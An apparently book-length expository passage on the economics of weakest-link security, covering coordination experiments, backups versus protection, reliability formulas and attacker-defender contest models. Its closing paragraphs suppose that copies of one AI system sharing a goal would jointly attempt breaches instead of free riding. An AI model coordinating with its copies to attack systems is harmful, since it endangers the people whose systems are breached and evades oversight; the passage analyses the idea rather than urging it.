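Everyone choosing the same effort level is an equilibrium at each of the seven levels, and everyone prefers the highest. Yet within ten rounds, 72% of the students had reached the lowest effort, which was the most common final choice in every session. The experimenters then made effort free. In the first round, 84% chose the highest level, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the cost returned, 84% again reached the lowest effort within five rounds.

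The students' behavior when effort was free shows they understood that a high minimum was good for them. They chose lower levels when effort was costly because they risked paying for effort that someone else's low choice would waste. Suppose a student is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects each of the others to choose one of those two levels as well. Choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will choose it. A single partner must therefore be at least 50% likely to choose 7, while each of 15 others choosing independently must be more than 95% likely to do so.

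Large groups are fragile even when effort costs nothing. If each of 15 people has a 96% chance of choosing the highest level of effort, all of them will do so only about 54% of the time. Similarly, a company could remain exposed even if 96% of its staff installed a free security update.

Small groups sometimes did better. In *When and Why?*, a survey of later experiments, Devetag and Ortmann report that pairs in van Huyck and colleagues' study reached the best equilibrium when the same two people played together repeatedly, but not when partners changed at random each round. If you know you will meet the same partner again, it is worth choosing a high effort early, even at a loss, to show what you intend to do.

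Several other teams repeated the large-group experiment with the same payoffs and 6 to 14 players, and saw the same collapse. Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude that such failures are likely to be the exception, in and outside the laboratory, because so many changes can prevent them. It helps to lower the cost of effort, raise the reward for the best outcome, play more rounds, or let players announce what they intend to choose. Starting with a small group and adding players slowly also helps, as long as newcomers learn how well the group has done so far.

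The review's list of remedies is more convincing than its conclusion about how common failure is, because it covered the experiments qualitatively and had no data on how often real groups have these advantages. Two banks that share a payment system and talk every week probably have them, so the best equilibrium is a reasonable prediction in their case. It is a poor prediction for thousands of strangers whose computers share a network, because they lack these advantages.

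Members may also be unsure of one another's costs. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, a preliminary draft by Barbieri and Malueg (2011), analyzes a weakest-link game in which each player knows only its own cost. Zero effort is still an equilibrium, and even the best equilibrium is inefficient, because a player with a low cost holds back in case somebody else's is high. In one example, the benefit from a level *G* of the good is *G* − *G*²/2, and the chance that a player's cost is below *c* is √*c*, for costs between 0 and 1. Two players then provide ⅓ of a unit on average, compared with ½ if each knew the other's cost.

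Talking closes this gap if the players can state their exact costs. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, and the players do as well as if they had known one another's costs from the start. But if they can only report whether their costs come from a generally favorable or unfavorable range, telling the truth is no longer an equilibrium. This matters for companies and intelligence agencies, which often want to keep their security details secret.

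### Backups as a way out

A member who doubts the others can also prepare for failure. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang distinguish protection, such as a firewall, which makes a breach less likely, from self-insurance, such as a backup, which reduces the loss from a breach. In their model, each member of a network can buy any amount of either. Protection follows the weakest-link rule, but self-insurance helps only the member who buys it.

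Suppose each member expects to lose 10 to attacks if it does nothing, and that full protection costs 4 and full insurance costs 6. If everyone protects fully, each pays 4 and loses nothing, which is the best outcome. If everyone protects halfway, each pays 2 and still expects to lose 5, for a total of 7, so a member would rather pay 6 for insurance. Once insured, it has no reason to pay for protection as well, and dropping its protection exposes all the others.

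Members stop protecting when the shared level falls below

(expected loss − cost of insurance) ÷ (expected loss − cost of protection).

In this example, the threshold is (10 − 6) ÷ (10 − 4), or two thirds. If the price of insurance falls to 5, the threshold rises to five sixths, so cheaper backups make joint protection harder to sustain. If insurance costs less than protection, no level of joint protection can last.

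At these prices, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to insure and nobody to protect, and large groups are likely to end up there. If each member has a 1% chance of dropping its protection, the chance that at least one does is about 10% in a group of ten and 63% in a group of a hundred. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that the slightest rumor of a defection can cause a large group to stop protecting itself.

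Insurance also has the benefit of reducing each member's loss from 10 to 6 when the group fails to coordinate. The model is most realistic for attacks that destroy data or interrupt work, since a backup can restore deleted files but cannot make a stolen secret private again.

### When only the least protected member is harmed

People often call the member who is easiest to attack the weakest link, even when a breach harms nobody else. Grossklags and colleagues call this case a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker breaches whoever has the lowest protection and leaves the others alone. Spammers looking for computers to send junk mail from behave this way, because any computer will do and the least protected one takes the least effort to breach.

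Under weakest link, protection above the group's minimum is wasted, but in the weakest-target game a member benefits from being slightly above the minimum, because the attacker then targets someone else. If the attacker can always breach the least protected member, however strong its protection, there is no equilibrium unless members randomize their protection levels. The least protected member gains by moving just above another member, who then has the same reason to move.

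In another version of the game, full protection stops the attack. With the prices above, everyone protects fully, because anyone who did less would become the target. Ten members spend 40 in total. A central planner could spend far less by leaving one member unprotected, insuring it for 6 and giving the rest a trivial amount of protection. The unprotected member could be a honeypot, a decoy computer that exists only to attract attackers.

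The weakest-target game therefore tends to produce too much protection, while the weakest-link game tends to produce too little or none. A group can tell which game it is in by asking what happens to the other members after one is breached. If the intruder can use a stolen password to move through the whole network, the game is weakest link. All members share the loss, and helping the least protected one makes everyone safer. If the damage stays on one machine, the game is weakest target, and helping the least protected member may only send the attacker to the next weakest member.

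## Products, thresholds and mixed rules

When one careless member can expose a shared network, Hirshleifer's formula measures the network's security by the minimum of the members' efforts. Engineers instead multiply the members' probabilities of keeping intruders out, and people call both versions "weakest link". If a network has a hundred members, each with an independent 99% chance of keeping intruders out, the minimum is 0.99, but the chance that all hundred succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

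### Every part must work

Engineers call a system that works only if all its parts work a series system. Huseby and Dahl, in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, give each part a state of 1 if it works and 0 if it has failed. The state of a series system is the product of its parts' states. It is also their minimum, because a single zero makes both of them zero. The two formulas separate when we know only each part's probability of working, *p*ᵢ. If the parts fail independently, the system works with probability

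*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

On Anarchia, extra stretches of dike of equal height do no harm, because the sea rises to the same height everywhere. In a series system of independent parts, every extra part is another chance of failure. For a hundred members to have a 99% chance of all succeeding, each could fail only about once in 10,000 times. (An attacker whose intrusion takes several steps in a row faces the same arithmetic.)

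The product rule also affects where to spend. A series system whose parts have reliabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 works with probability 0.846. Raising the worst part's reliability by 0.01 adds 0.0094 to that probability, and raising the best part's by 0.01 adds 0.0086. Under the minimum rule, improving the best part would add nothing.

Free riding returns as well. Take two agents who each value a working system at 1, pay 0.20 per unit of effort, and protect one part each, which works with probability 1 − *e*^(−*x*). Under the minimum, the best equilibrium would again be the optimum, with a reliability of 0.80. Under the product, agent 1 stops adding effort where

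(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂ = 0.20,

because its effort pays off only when agent 2's part works too. In the best equilibrium each part works with probability 0.72 and the system with probability 0.52. At the optimum those figures would be 0.89 and 0.79. One agent's extra effort now helps both agents even if the other does not match it, but only one of them pays. Hirshleifer's reassuring result about weakest link therefore does not extend to every system in which all parts must work.

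The minimum and the product give the same result if protection is all or nothing. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, Hausken (2002) lets each agent either pay a fixed cost for a part that is certain to work or pay nothing for one that is certain to fail. A series system then often becomes a coordination game like the one on Anarchia.

### One part is enough

A parallel system works if at least one of its parts works. Its state is the maximum of the parts' states, as under best shot, but with independent parts its reliability is

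1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

Two parts with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 give 0.85, although the better one offers only 0.7. Three parts at 0.9 give 0.999.

The best-shot rule suits a software patch, but the parallel formula suits emergency generators, because a second generator may start on a day when the first does not. The formula treats each part's reliability as fixed, which is a safer assumption for generators than for people. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, for example, each guard becomes less reliable as the number of guards grows.

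### Between the minimum and the maximum

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, study a single formula that covers all three of Hirshleifer's rules and the ground between them. With equal weights it is

*X* = [(*x*₁^*ρ* + *x*₂^*ρ* + … + *x*ₙ^*ρ*) ÷ *n*]^(1/*ρ*).

Economists call this formula constant-elasticity because a single number, *ρ*, fixes how easily one contribution can substitute for another. At *ρ* = 1 the formula gives the average (the sum divided by *n*). It approaches the minimum as *ρ* falls toward minus infinity and the maximum as *ρ* rises toward infinity.

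| *ρ* | Levels 2, 5, 8 | Raise 2 to 3 | Raise 5 to 6 | Raise 8 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward −∞ (weakest link) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 3.64 | 4.56 | 3.79 | 3.70 |
| Toward 0 | 4.31 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| 1 (summation) | 5 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 5.57 | 5.72 | 5.89 | 6.06 |
| Toward +∞ (best shot) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

As its exponent approaches zero, the formula approaches the *n*th root of the product of the contributions. If the contributions are the parts' reliabilities, a series system of independent parts therefore falls between weakest link and summation.

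Economists call goods in that range "weaker-link" goods. The smallest contribution matters most, the next smallest second most, and the larger ones still count. For "better-shot" goods, where *ρ* is above 1, the order is reversed. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that these milder forms fit international problems better than the strict weakest-link and best-shot rules. They class virus protection among networked users as a weaker-link good. One of their better-shot examples is the polio vaccine, where the second-best research effort also brought benefits.

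Under a pure minimum, a unit supplied by only one player is worthless, but a small departure from that rule can bring free riding back. In one of Arce and Sandler's games, two players can each supply 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. Each receives a benefit of 3 if only one unit is supplied, 4 if both supply one, 6.5 if one supplies two and the other one, and 8 if both supply two. If both supply two units, each nets 4, but either could net 4.5 by cutting back to one. In the only pure-strategy equilibria, one player supplies a single unit and nets 1, while the other supplies nothing and nets 3.

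Arce and Sandler propose a mediator, such as an international body, who privately tells each player how much to supply. The mediator chooses with equal probability among three options: asking both players for two units, asking the first for one and the second for two, or the reverse. A player asked for two units cannot tell whether the other will supply one or two, and has nothing to gain by disobeying. If both comply, each nets 3.67 on average, more than even the free rider gets without a mediator. The arrangement is fragile, though, because a player asked for two units would do equally well by supplying one or none.

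Cornes and Hartley's results cast doubt on the best equilibrium under weakest link. Suppose each member of a group has a budget of 12, and its payoff is whatever it keeps multiplied by *X*. Under the pure minimum, everyone contributes 6 in the best equilibrium. For any *ρ* below 1, however negative, there is only one equilibrium in which the group supplies anything, and in it everyone contributes 12 ÷ (*n* + 1). That is 4 in a group of two and 1 in a group of eleven. When all contribute equally, one member's extra unit raises *X* by only 1/*n*, so each member gets a small part of the benefit it creates. The Texas A&M students also did badly in large groups, but they were playing a pure minimum game and did badly because they doubted one another.

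The main lesson of best shot is more robust. Cornes and Hartley show that, with preferences of this kind, every equilibrium has a single contributor once *ρ* is high enough, as under best shot. At somewhat lower values, an equilibrium may have several contributors, but a smaller set of them could also sustain an equilibrium and would supply more.

They also find that a transfer between players can settle who volunteers. Suppose two players each have a budget of 8 under best shot. If player 1 expects to be the provider, it contributes 4, and the payoffs are 16 for player 1 and 32 for player 2. If player 1 instead gives half its budget to player 2 first, the only equilibrium has player 2 contributing 6, and the payoffs rise to 24 and 36. Similarly, a company that expects to maintain a shared program alone might do better to fund somebody else to maintain it.

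### How many breaches are too many

Some systems can survive the loss of a few parts but not many. Suppose a defender has twenty targets, and an attacker has a 5% chance of breaching each, independently of the others. The expected number of breaches is 1. The chance of at least one is 64%, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3%.

Whether this is a good defense depends on how harm rises with the number of breaches. Let a total loss cost $20 million.

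| What the targets hold | When harm occurs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one secret | The first breach costs everything | $12.8 million |
| Equal shares of the money | Each breach costs $1 million | $1 million |
| Servers, of which any 16 can carry the load | The fifth breach costs everything | $51,000 |

The same locks and the same attacker produce expected losses that differ by a factor of about 250.

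The servers follow a threshold rule. Engineers call them a 16-out-of-20 system, and a series system of twenty parts is the 20-out-of-20 case, while a parallel one is 1-out-of-20. If each of *n* independent parts works with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* work is

∑ C(*n*, *i*)·*p*^*i*·(1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* parts from *n*. When the defender needs *k* parts, the attacker needs to breach *n* − *k* + 1, which here is 20 − 16 + 1, or 5.

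Thresholds make the outcome very sensitive to the quality of each defense. If the defender halves the chance of a breach at each target to 2.5%, the chance of at least one breach falls only from 64% to 40%, while the chance of five or more falls by a factor of about 23. If a better attacker instead raises the chance at each target to 25%, the servers fail 59% of the time. A comfortable margin against today's attackers may therefore almost disappear against somewhat stronger ones.

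These figures assume the attacker's behavior is fixed. Thresholds are much harder to analyze when both sides choose where to spend. Paarporn and Marden (2026) report in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* that, for contests won by taking a majority of the targets, researchers have derived exact equilibrium strategies only when there are three targets.

### Rules inside rules

A message can cross a network if at least one route is open, and a route is open only if all its nodes hold. To stop the message, the attacker has to breach at least one node on every route. Paarporn and Marden call the defender's objective "Best-shot of Weakest-link". Kovenock and Roberson combine the two rules in a similar way in their sub-networks to work out what each side would spend.

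Calculating the reliability of such a network starts with the inner rule. Paarporn and Marden's diagram has three separate routes with four nodes each. If each node holds with probability 0.9, each route is open with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656, and at least one of the three is open with probability 0.959.

The order of nesting matters. If messages could switch routes after every node, the network would need only one working node out of three at each of four stages. It would then work with probability 0.996, failing about a tenth as often with the same twelve nodes. Huseby and Dahl prove more generally that duplicating each component is at least as good as duplicating the whole system. The theorem holds each node's reliability fixed, but in a computer network, the links that let messages switch routes might also help an intruder spread.

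Not every system divides neatly into such groups, as ReliaWiki's *RBDs and Analytical System Reliability*, an engineering reference, points out. Huseby and Dahl's example is a bridge: two routes of two nodes each, with a link between their midpoints. Their method is to treat the cases where the link works and where it has failed separately, then average the two. If every part works with probability 0.9, the result is

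0.9 × 0.9801 + 0.1 × 0.9639 = 0.978,

compared with 0.964 if there were no link at all.

A threshold can also be written as a nested rule. A system that needs two of its three parts works if any of the three possible pairs works. But the pairs share parts, so they are not independent. If each part has a reliability of 0.9, treating the pairs as independent would give a system reliability of 0.993 instead of the correct 0.972.

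### When parts fail together

Separate parts may not be independent either. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, from the engineering handbook of the US standards agency NIST, lists independence among the assumptions of its series model. Huseby and Dahl give two common reasons why this assumption fails. Parts may be exposed to the same conditions, as the parts of a windmill are to the weather, or the failure of one part may put more load on the others, as in a bridge. In computing, the common cause may be a flaw in software that every machine runs.

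Suppose one flaw is the only way into any of the twenty targets, and the attacker has a 5% chance of finding it. Each target still has a 5% chance of being breached, but now either all of them are breached or none are. The table compares this with other arrangements that leave each target's risk at 5%.

| How the breaches are related | Expected breaches | At least one | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
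| The attacker picks one target at random and always gets in | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Independent | 1 | 64% | 0.3% |
| 1% chance of a flaw that opens all; otherwise independent | 1 | 57% | 1.1% |
| One flaw opens all or none | 1 | 5% | 5% |

The shared flaw raises the servers' chance of failure from 0.3% to 5%. Even a 1% chance of such a flaw makes failure about four times as likely as it would be if the servers failed independently. The shared flaw makes the twenty copies of a secret safer, because the attacker has one chance instead of twenty. Expected additive damage is the same in every row.

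Huseby and Dahl prove more generally that when parts tend to fail together, assuming independence understates the reliability of a series system and overstates that of a parallel system. If the hundred network members at 0.99 always fail together, they all succeed with probability 0.99, which is again the minimum. Three generators at 0.9 that all depend on the same faulty switch work with probability 0.9, so the two spares don't improve reliability.

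This is a weak argument for running the same software everywhere, even in a series system, because it holds each target's risk constant. A flaw that opens twenty targets is worth more to an attacker than a flaw that opens one, so attackers will probably search harder for it. The theorem also no longer applies when an attacker concentrates on one target at a time, because breaches are then less likely to occur together, as in the top row of the table.

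### How to identify the rule

Suppose a hospital keeps copies of its patient records at three sites, and an intruder who breaches a site can read and delete the copy there. Each site has a 10% chance of a breach.

1. Choose one harm and say who suffers it. The theft of the records and their permanent loss are different harms, and the same three sites may follow a different rule for each.
2. Work out the harm from one breach, then from two, and so on. One breach is enough for theft, so secrecy depends on a series system. Permanent loss takes three, so the survival of the records depends on a parallel one. If breaches are independent, the chance of theft is 27% and the chance of permanent loss is 0.1%.
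3. If it matters which sites fall as well as how many, look for groups and work from the inner rule outward.
4. Ask what happens if the best-protected site improves further. If nothing changes, the rule is the minimum. If the gain is smaller than at the worst site, it is a product or another weaker-link rule. Equal gains everywhere point to summation, and larger gains at the best site point to better shot or best shot.
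5. Look for anything the sites share, such as software, a supplier or an administrator. If a single stolen password is the only way into all three sites, the chance of theft falls from 27% to 10%, but the chance of permanent loss rises from 0.1% to 10%.

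## When one breach is enough for the attacker

The hospital example assumed that each site had a fixed 10% chance of a breach. In reality, intruders and defenders both choose how much to spend and where. An intruder who wants one copy of the records can spend their whole budget on a single site, while the hospital has to protect all three without knowing which one the intruder will try.

Economists model this as a game between a defender who succeeds only by holding all *n* targets and an attacker who succeeds by breaching any one of them. Success is worth *D* to the defender and *A* to the attacker. Further breaches don't increase the attacker's payoff, and the loser doesn't recover what it spent. Both sides choose their spending at the same time.

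### Two rules for winning a target

A contest success function is a formula that turns two sides' spending on a target into each side's chance of winning it. Under the lottery rule, a side's chance equals its share of the total spending, so a defender who spends 10 against an attacker's 5 holds the target with probability 10/15, or about 0.67. Under the winner-take-all, or auction, rule, the side that spends more always wins, so this defender would hold the target.

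Both rules are special cases of one formula. If the defender spends *d* and the attacker spends *a*, the defender holds the target with probability

*d*^*r* ÷ (*d*^*r* + *a*^*r*).

At *r* = 1 this is the lottery rule, and as *r* rises it approaches the winner-take-all rule. If the defender spends 10 and the attacker spends 5, the defender's chance of winning is 0.80 at *r* = 2 and 0.97 at *r* = 5. The higher *r* is, the less the outcome depends on luck. A safe that takes ten hours to drill is secure against a thief who has only five, so winner-take-all describes that contest reasonably well. Whether a hurried employee clicks on a fraudulent link depends much more on luck, which the lottery rule allows for.

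The winner-take-all rule may be a useful approximation even though few real contests are entirely free of luck. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, treat it as a benchmark for any *r* above 2, because a contest over a single target then has an equilibrium with the same payoffs as under the winner-take-all rule.

### Holding every target under the lottery rule

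Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study the game under the lottery rule. As long as *D* is at least (*n* − 1)·*A*, each side spends a fixed amount and divides it equally among the targets. The two sides' amounts are in the same ratio as their values, so the defender holds any one target with probability

*p* = *D* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

and all of them with probability *p*^*n*. The defender spends *A*·*p*^(*n*+1) on each target, and the attacker spends *A*·(1 − *p*)·*p*^*n*.

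Suppose the defender values success at 200 and the attacker at 40. The defender holds one target with probability 0.83 but all of four with probability only 0.48, even though it spends 64 in total and the attacker spends 13. Its expected payoff is

*p*^(*n*+1)·[*D* − (*n* − 1)·*A*],

which falls from 139 with one target to 32 with four and zero with six.

The attacker needs to breach only one target but attacks all four, because the first unit it spends on a target adds more to its chance of a breach than any later unit. It would succeed 44% of the time if it spent all 13 units on one target, but succeeds 52% of the time by spreading them over all four.

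With more than six targets, the defender sometimes gives up entirely. It defends with probability *D* ÷ [(*n* − 1)·*A*], and when it does, it spends

*D*·(*n* − 1)^*n* ÷ *n*^(*n*+1)

on each target. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, restate this result but leave the factor *D* out of the formula for the defender's spending. It must be there, because their own figure of 15.8 for four targets is (81 ÷ 1,024) × 200.

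With ten targets, the defender in the example defends 56% of the time. When it does, it holds each target with probability 0.90 and all ten with probability 0.35, so its overall chance of success is 0.19. Its expected gain is zero whether it defends or gives up. If it always defended, the attacker would spend more and the defender would expect a loss. If it always gave up, the attacker would spend almost nothing, and the defender could then profit from a small investment in defense.

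Clark and Konrad find that the defender's payoff falls to zero when there are many targets, even if the defender has an advantage at each one. If every unit of the defender's spending counted as two in the example, the effect on the contest would be the same as doubling *D*, so the payoff would reach zero at eleven targets instead of six.

### One random strike under the winner-take-all rule

Kovenock and Roberson solve the game under the winner-take-all rule and find that, in every equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one target, which it picks at random, and the defender protects either all the targets or none. They call the attacker's behavior a "guerrilla warfare" strategy.

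Both sides must use mixed strategies, which means randomizing how much they spend, because the opponent could exploit any fixed amount. If the defender always spent 10 on each target, the attacker would spend 10.01 on one of them. If the attacker always did that, the defender would spend slightly more.

Suppose there are four targets, and winning is worth 200 to the defender and 40 to the attacker. The defender can draw a number between 0 and 40, with every number equally likely, and spend that amount on each target. The attacker doesn't attack a fifth of the time. Otherwise it picks one target at random and spends an amount drawn in the same way. Each side is equally likely to draw the higher number, so half the attacks succeed. The attacker therefore wins 40% of the time and the defender 60%.

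A second strike would waste the attacker's money. Suppose the defender spends the same amount on each of two targets, and the attacker spends 30 on one and 10 on the other. The smaller attack succeeds only if the defender spent less than 10 on each target, in which case the larger attack succeeds too. Kovenock and Roberson show that the defender could also draw a separate amount for each target. A second strike would then sometimes succeed where the first failed, but not often enough to cover its cost.

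The outcome depends on whether *D* is larger than *n*·*A*. If it is, the attacker strikes with probability *n*·*A* ÷ *D*, and the defender's expected payoff is *D* − *n*·*A*. If *D* is smaller, the attacker always strikes, and the defender gives up with probability 1 − *D* ÷ (*n*·*A*) and expects to gain nothing. (A target with a duplicate, where the attacker must take both copies, counts as only half a target in this comparison.)

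The table compares the two rules for a defender who values success at 200 and an attacker who values it at 40.

| Targets | Lottery: chance of holding all | Lottery: defender's payoff | Winner-take-all: chance of holding all | Winner-take-all: defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 139 | 0.90 | 160 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 93 | 0.80 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 32 | 0.60 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 13 | 0.50 | 0 |
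| 6 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Having more targets hurts the defender however much luck is involved, but the amount of luck changes the pattern of attacks. Under the lottery rule, a defender should expect attacks on every target at once. Under winner-take-all, it should expect one serious attack at a time, so a lack of attacks on the other targets is no evidence that they are well protected.

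In *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) study a terrorist group that can use conventional or suicide attacks. Suicide attacks do more damage for their cost but come only in whole units. The group again strikes at most one target and may strike none. When it attacks, it doesn't always choose the more efficient method.

These models assume that both sides choose at the same time, so the attacker cannot see the defenses before it strikes. Arce and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that defenders can usually hide their resources or move them at random too quickly for an attacker to react. The argument is less convincing for a fixed wall or for software that an attacker has plenty of time to study.

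Under winner-take-all, secrecy doesn't raise the defender's average payoff. If the attacker could see the defenses, the defender could deter it by spending 40 on each of the four targets, because no breach would then be worth its cost. This would cost 160 in total and guarantee success, for a payoff of 40. With hidden defenses, the defender spends 80 on average and succeeds 60% of the time, which also gives an average payoff of 40. A defender that can't tolerate even one failure might therefore prefer visible defenses, if it can afford them.

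### Fixed budgets

A security team often has a budget to spend and no reason to save any of it. Paarporn and Marden give the result for this case under the winner-take-all rule. If the defender's budget is *X* and the attacker's is *Y*, the defender holds all *n* targets with probability

1 − *n*·*Y* ÷ (2*X*) if *X* is at least *n*·*Y*, and

*X* ÷ (2*n*·*Y*) if it is smaller.

This is the chance the defender would have on a single target if the attacker's budget were *n* times larger. The defender spends the same random amount on every target, so adding a dollar of protection to each one costs *n* dollars. The attacker spends everything on one target. In effect, the two sides compete for a single target, the defender with a budget of *X* ÷ *n* and the attacker with *Y*.

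The formula follows from this comparison. If *X* ÷ *n* is larger, the attacker can afford to match the defender's range of spending only part of the time, so it strikes with probability *n*·*Y* ÷ *X* and wins half the time when it does. If *Y* is larger, the defender must sometimes stay out, so it covers the targets with probability *X* ÷ (*n*·*Y*) and holds them half the time when it does.

Take a defender with $10 million and an attacker with $1 million.

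| Targets | Chance of holding all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

With the same budgets under additive damage, the defender would expect to keep 95% of the total value regardless of the number of targets. If it must hold every target, its budget has to grow in proportion to their number to keep its chance of success constant. With twenty entrances, either closing ten or doubling the budget would raise that chance from 0.25 to 0.50.

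The budgets in this model are averages, so a side can spend more on one occasion if it spends less on another. If the attacker could never spend more than $1 million at a time, a defender with $10 million could put $1 million on each of ten targets and never lose, provided that ties go to the defender. Under the formula, the defender has only an even chance, because the attacker may sometimes spend up to $2 million. The model therefore suits a criminal group that can save up for a large operation better than one with a strict limit on every attack.

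### What people do in the laboratory

Kovenock and colleagues tested both contest rules on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student played against a changing, anonymous opponent in a game with four targets. Half the students played under the lottery rule and half under winner-take-all. The defender always valued success at 200 tokens. The attacker valued it at 40 tokens for 20 rounds and at 80 for another 20, in an order that varied between sessions. Students switched roles halfway through each set of 20. They lost the tokens they spent, whether they won or not.

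| Rule and attacker's value | Attacker's spending per target (predicted, actual) | Defender's spending per target (predicted, actual) | Defender's success (predicted, actual) | Defender's payoff (predicted, actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 3.2, 4.4 | 16.1, 19.4 | 48%, 49% | 32.2, 20.6 |
| Lottery, 80 | 5.3, 7.8 | 13.1, 19.3 | 26%, 32% | 0, −14.1 |
| Winner-take-all, 40 | 4.0, 4.4 | 20.0, 24.4 | 60%, 67% | 40.0, 36.2 |
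| Winner-take-all, 80 | 6.3, 7.7 | 15.6, 15.8 | 31%, 32% | 0, 3.9 |

Under winner-take-all, the students' choices were close to the theory's predictions. Attackers attacked at most one of the four targets 89% of the time when they valued success at 40, and 81% of the time when they valued it at 80. At the higher value, the theory predicts that defenders cover all four targets 62.5% of the time and none 37.5% of the time. The student defenders covered all four 62% of the time and none 30% of the time.

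Under the lottery rule, defenders again mostly covered either every target or none, in roughly the predicted proportions. When the attacker valued success at 80, defenders covered every target 84% of the time and none 12% of the time, compared with predictions of 83% and 17%. But the amount they spent on a target ranged from 0 to 50 instead of staying at one level.

In theory, the attackers should have struck all four targets every time, but they did so only 28% of the time. Almost 45% of the time they struck just one, as if they were playing under winner-take-all.

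This habit reduced the attackers' expected earnings. Against a defender who spends the predicted 16.1 on each target, an attacker who values success at 40 can expect to earn 7.8 by striking all four but at most 5.4 by striking one. Kovenock and colleagues found that striking all four was also the most profitable choice against the defenders the students actually faced. They doubt that random mistakes explain the pattern, because leaving a target alone is an especially expensive mistake under the lottery rule. They suggest that attackers may instead have focused on needing only one win.

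Both sides also spent more than predicted, especially under the lottery rule. Under that rule, attackers overspent by 38% when they valued success at 40 and by 47% when they valued it at 80. Defenders overspent by 20% and 47% in the same two cases. Under winner-take-all, the excess ranged from 1% to 22%. Players may have made errors or enjoyed winning for its own sake. Kovenock and colleagues also found some evidence that the less cautious students spent more.

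Both sides overspent, and the effects on who won largely canceled out. Defenders' success rates therefore stayed within seven percentage points of the predictions, but most payoffs fell well short of them. The theory correctly predicted the direction of most changes. When the attacker's value rose from 40 to 80, attackers spent more and won more often under both rules. Defenders cut their spending under winner-take-all, as predicted, but not under the lottery rule.

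The students knew the rules and both sides' values, and they saw the full result after every round. The experiment is good evidence of how people play these games, but not of which contest rule describes a real intrusion. The lottery result suggests that human attackers may concentrate on one target even when they would do better to spread out.

### Waiting for attacks to reveal the weak points

A defender often knows less about its weak points than the attacker does. A repeated game called the "iterated weakest link" models this. Without knowing what each attack would cost, the defender decides in each round which of several threats to protect against, if any. The attacker knows these costs and then exploits the threat that costs it least.

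Suppose a company has ten systems, one of which has a serious flaw. Securing a system costs $100,000, and a breach costs $300,000. If the company knew which system was flawed, it would spend $100,000 and be safe. Since it doesn't know, it can secure all ten for $1 million, or wait for the breach and then repair the system that failed, for a total of $400,000. Waiting is cheaper here, although an outsider who looked only at the breach might call it negligent.

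Waiting becomes less attractive as the number of flaws or the cost of a breach rises. With two flawed systems, the company would pay $800,000, which is less than $1 million, but with three it would pay $1.2 million. With one flawed system, the company should secure everything in advance if a breach would cost more than $900,000.

Payment card fraud in Britain followed a similar course, with the banks learning from each wave of fraud where to spend next. After banks introduced chip-based checks in shops and at cash machines, criminals used cloned cards at foreign machines that lacked the checks. They also made more purchases that didn't require the card itself. Many banks responded by giving customers devices that check a PIN for online payments.

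Waiting for a breach to show which system needs repair depends on surviving the first breach and noticing it. A bank can refund a stolen payment and fix the flaw, but a company that loses its only valuable secret has nothing left to protect. A spy who copies files without leaving a trace doesn't reveal which system was weak. The case for waiting is therefore strong when losses are frequent, visible and survivable, and weak when one breach gives the attacker everything.

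### Teams of attackers

The attacker in these models is a single decision-maker, but real attackers often work in groups. Varian left unfinished notes on teams of attackers whose members free ride, just as his defenders do.

Chowdhury and Topolyan analyze a contest between a best-shot team of attackers and a weakest-link group of defenders, in which the lottery rule determines the winner from the two groups' strengths. In every equilibrium, exactly one attacker makes any effort, and all the defenders make the same effort.

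Suppose each attacker values success at 40 and each defender at 200. In the best equilibrium for the defenders, the one active attacker spends 5.6 and every defender spends 27.8. The defenders win with probability 0.83, the same as a lone defender protecting one target against a lone attacker. The size of the attacking team doesn't affect this result.

The defenders can still fail to coordinate, as they could on Anarchia. If each expects the others to spend only 10, spending 10 is also an equilibrium. The active attacker then spends 10 as well, and the defenders' chance of winning falls to one half. Chowdhury and Topolyan rule out such outcomes only by assuming that members of a group can agree to change their efforts together.

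As in the best-shot game among defenders, the active member of an attacking group need not be the one who wants success most. A member who values success a little over a quarter as much as the keenest member does may do all the work while the keenest free rides. So knowing who would benefit most from an attack is not enough to identify who will carry it out.

Copies of one AI system probably would not free ride in the same way if they really share a common goal. This is an inference, because none of these models includes such copies. A free rider ignores the benefits of its effort to others, whereas copies with a common goal would count all the costs and benefits together, whichever copy did the work.

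Suppose two criminals would each gain 40 if either of them breached a target. An attempt costs 15 and succeeds half the time, independently of the other's attempt. If one of them tries, a second attempt would raise the chance of success from 50% to 75%. The second criminal stays out because that increase is worth only 10 to them, which is less than the 15 an attempt costs. The increase is worth 20 to the pair, so two copies of an AI system that valued a breach at 80 in total would both try.

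The inference depends on the copies sharing a goal, which running the same software doesn't guarantee. If each copy aimed only to complete its own task or save its own computing time, it might leave the work to the others.

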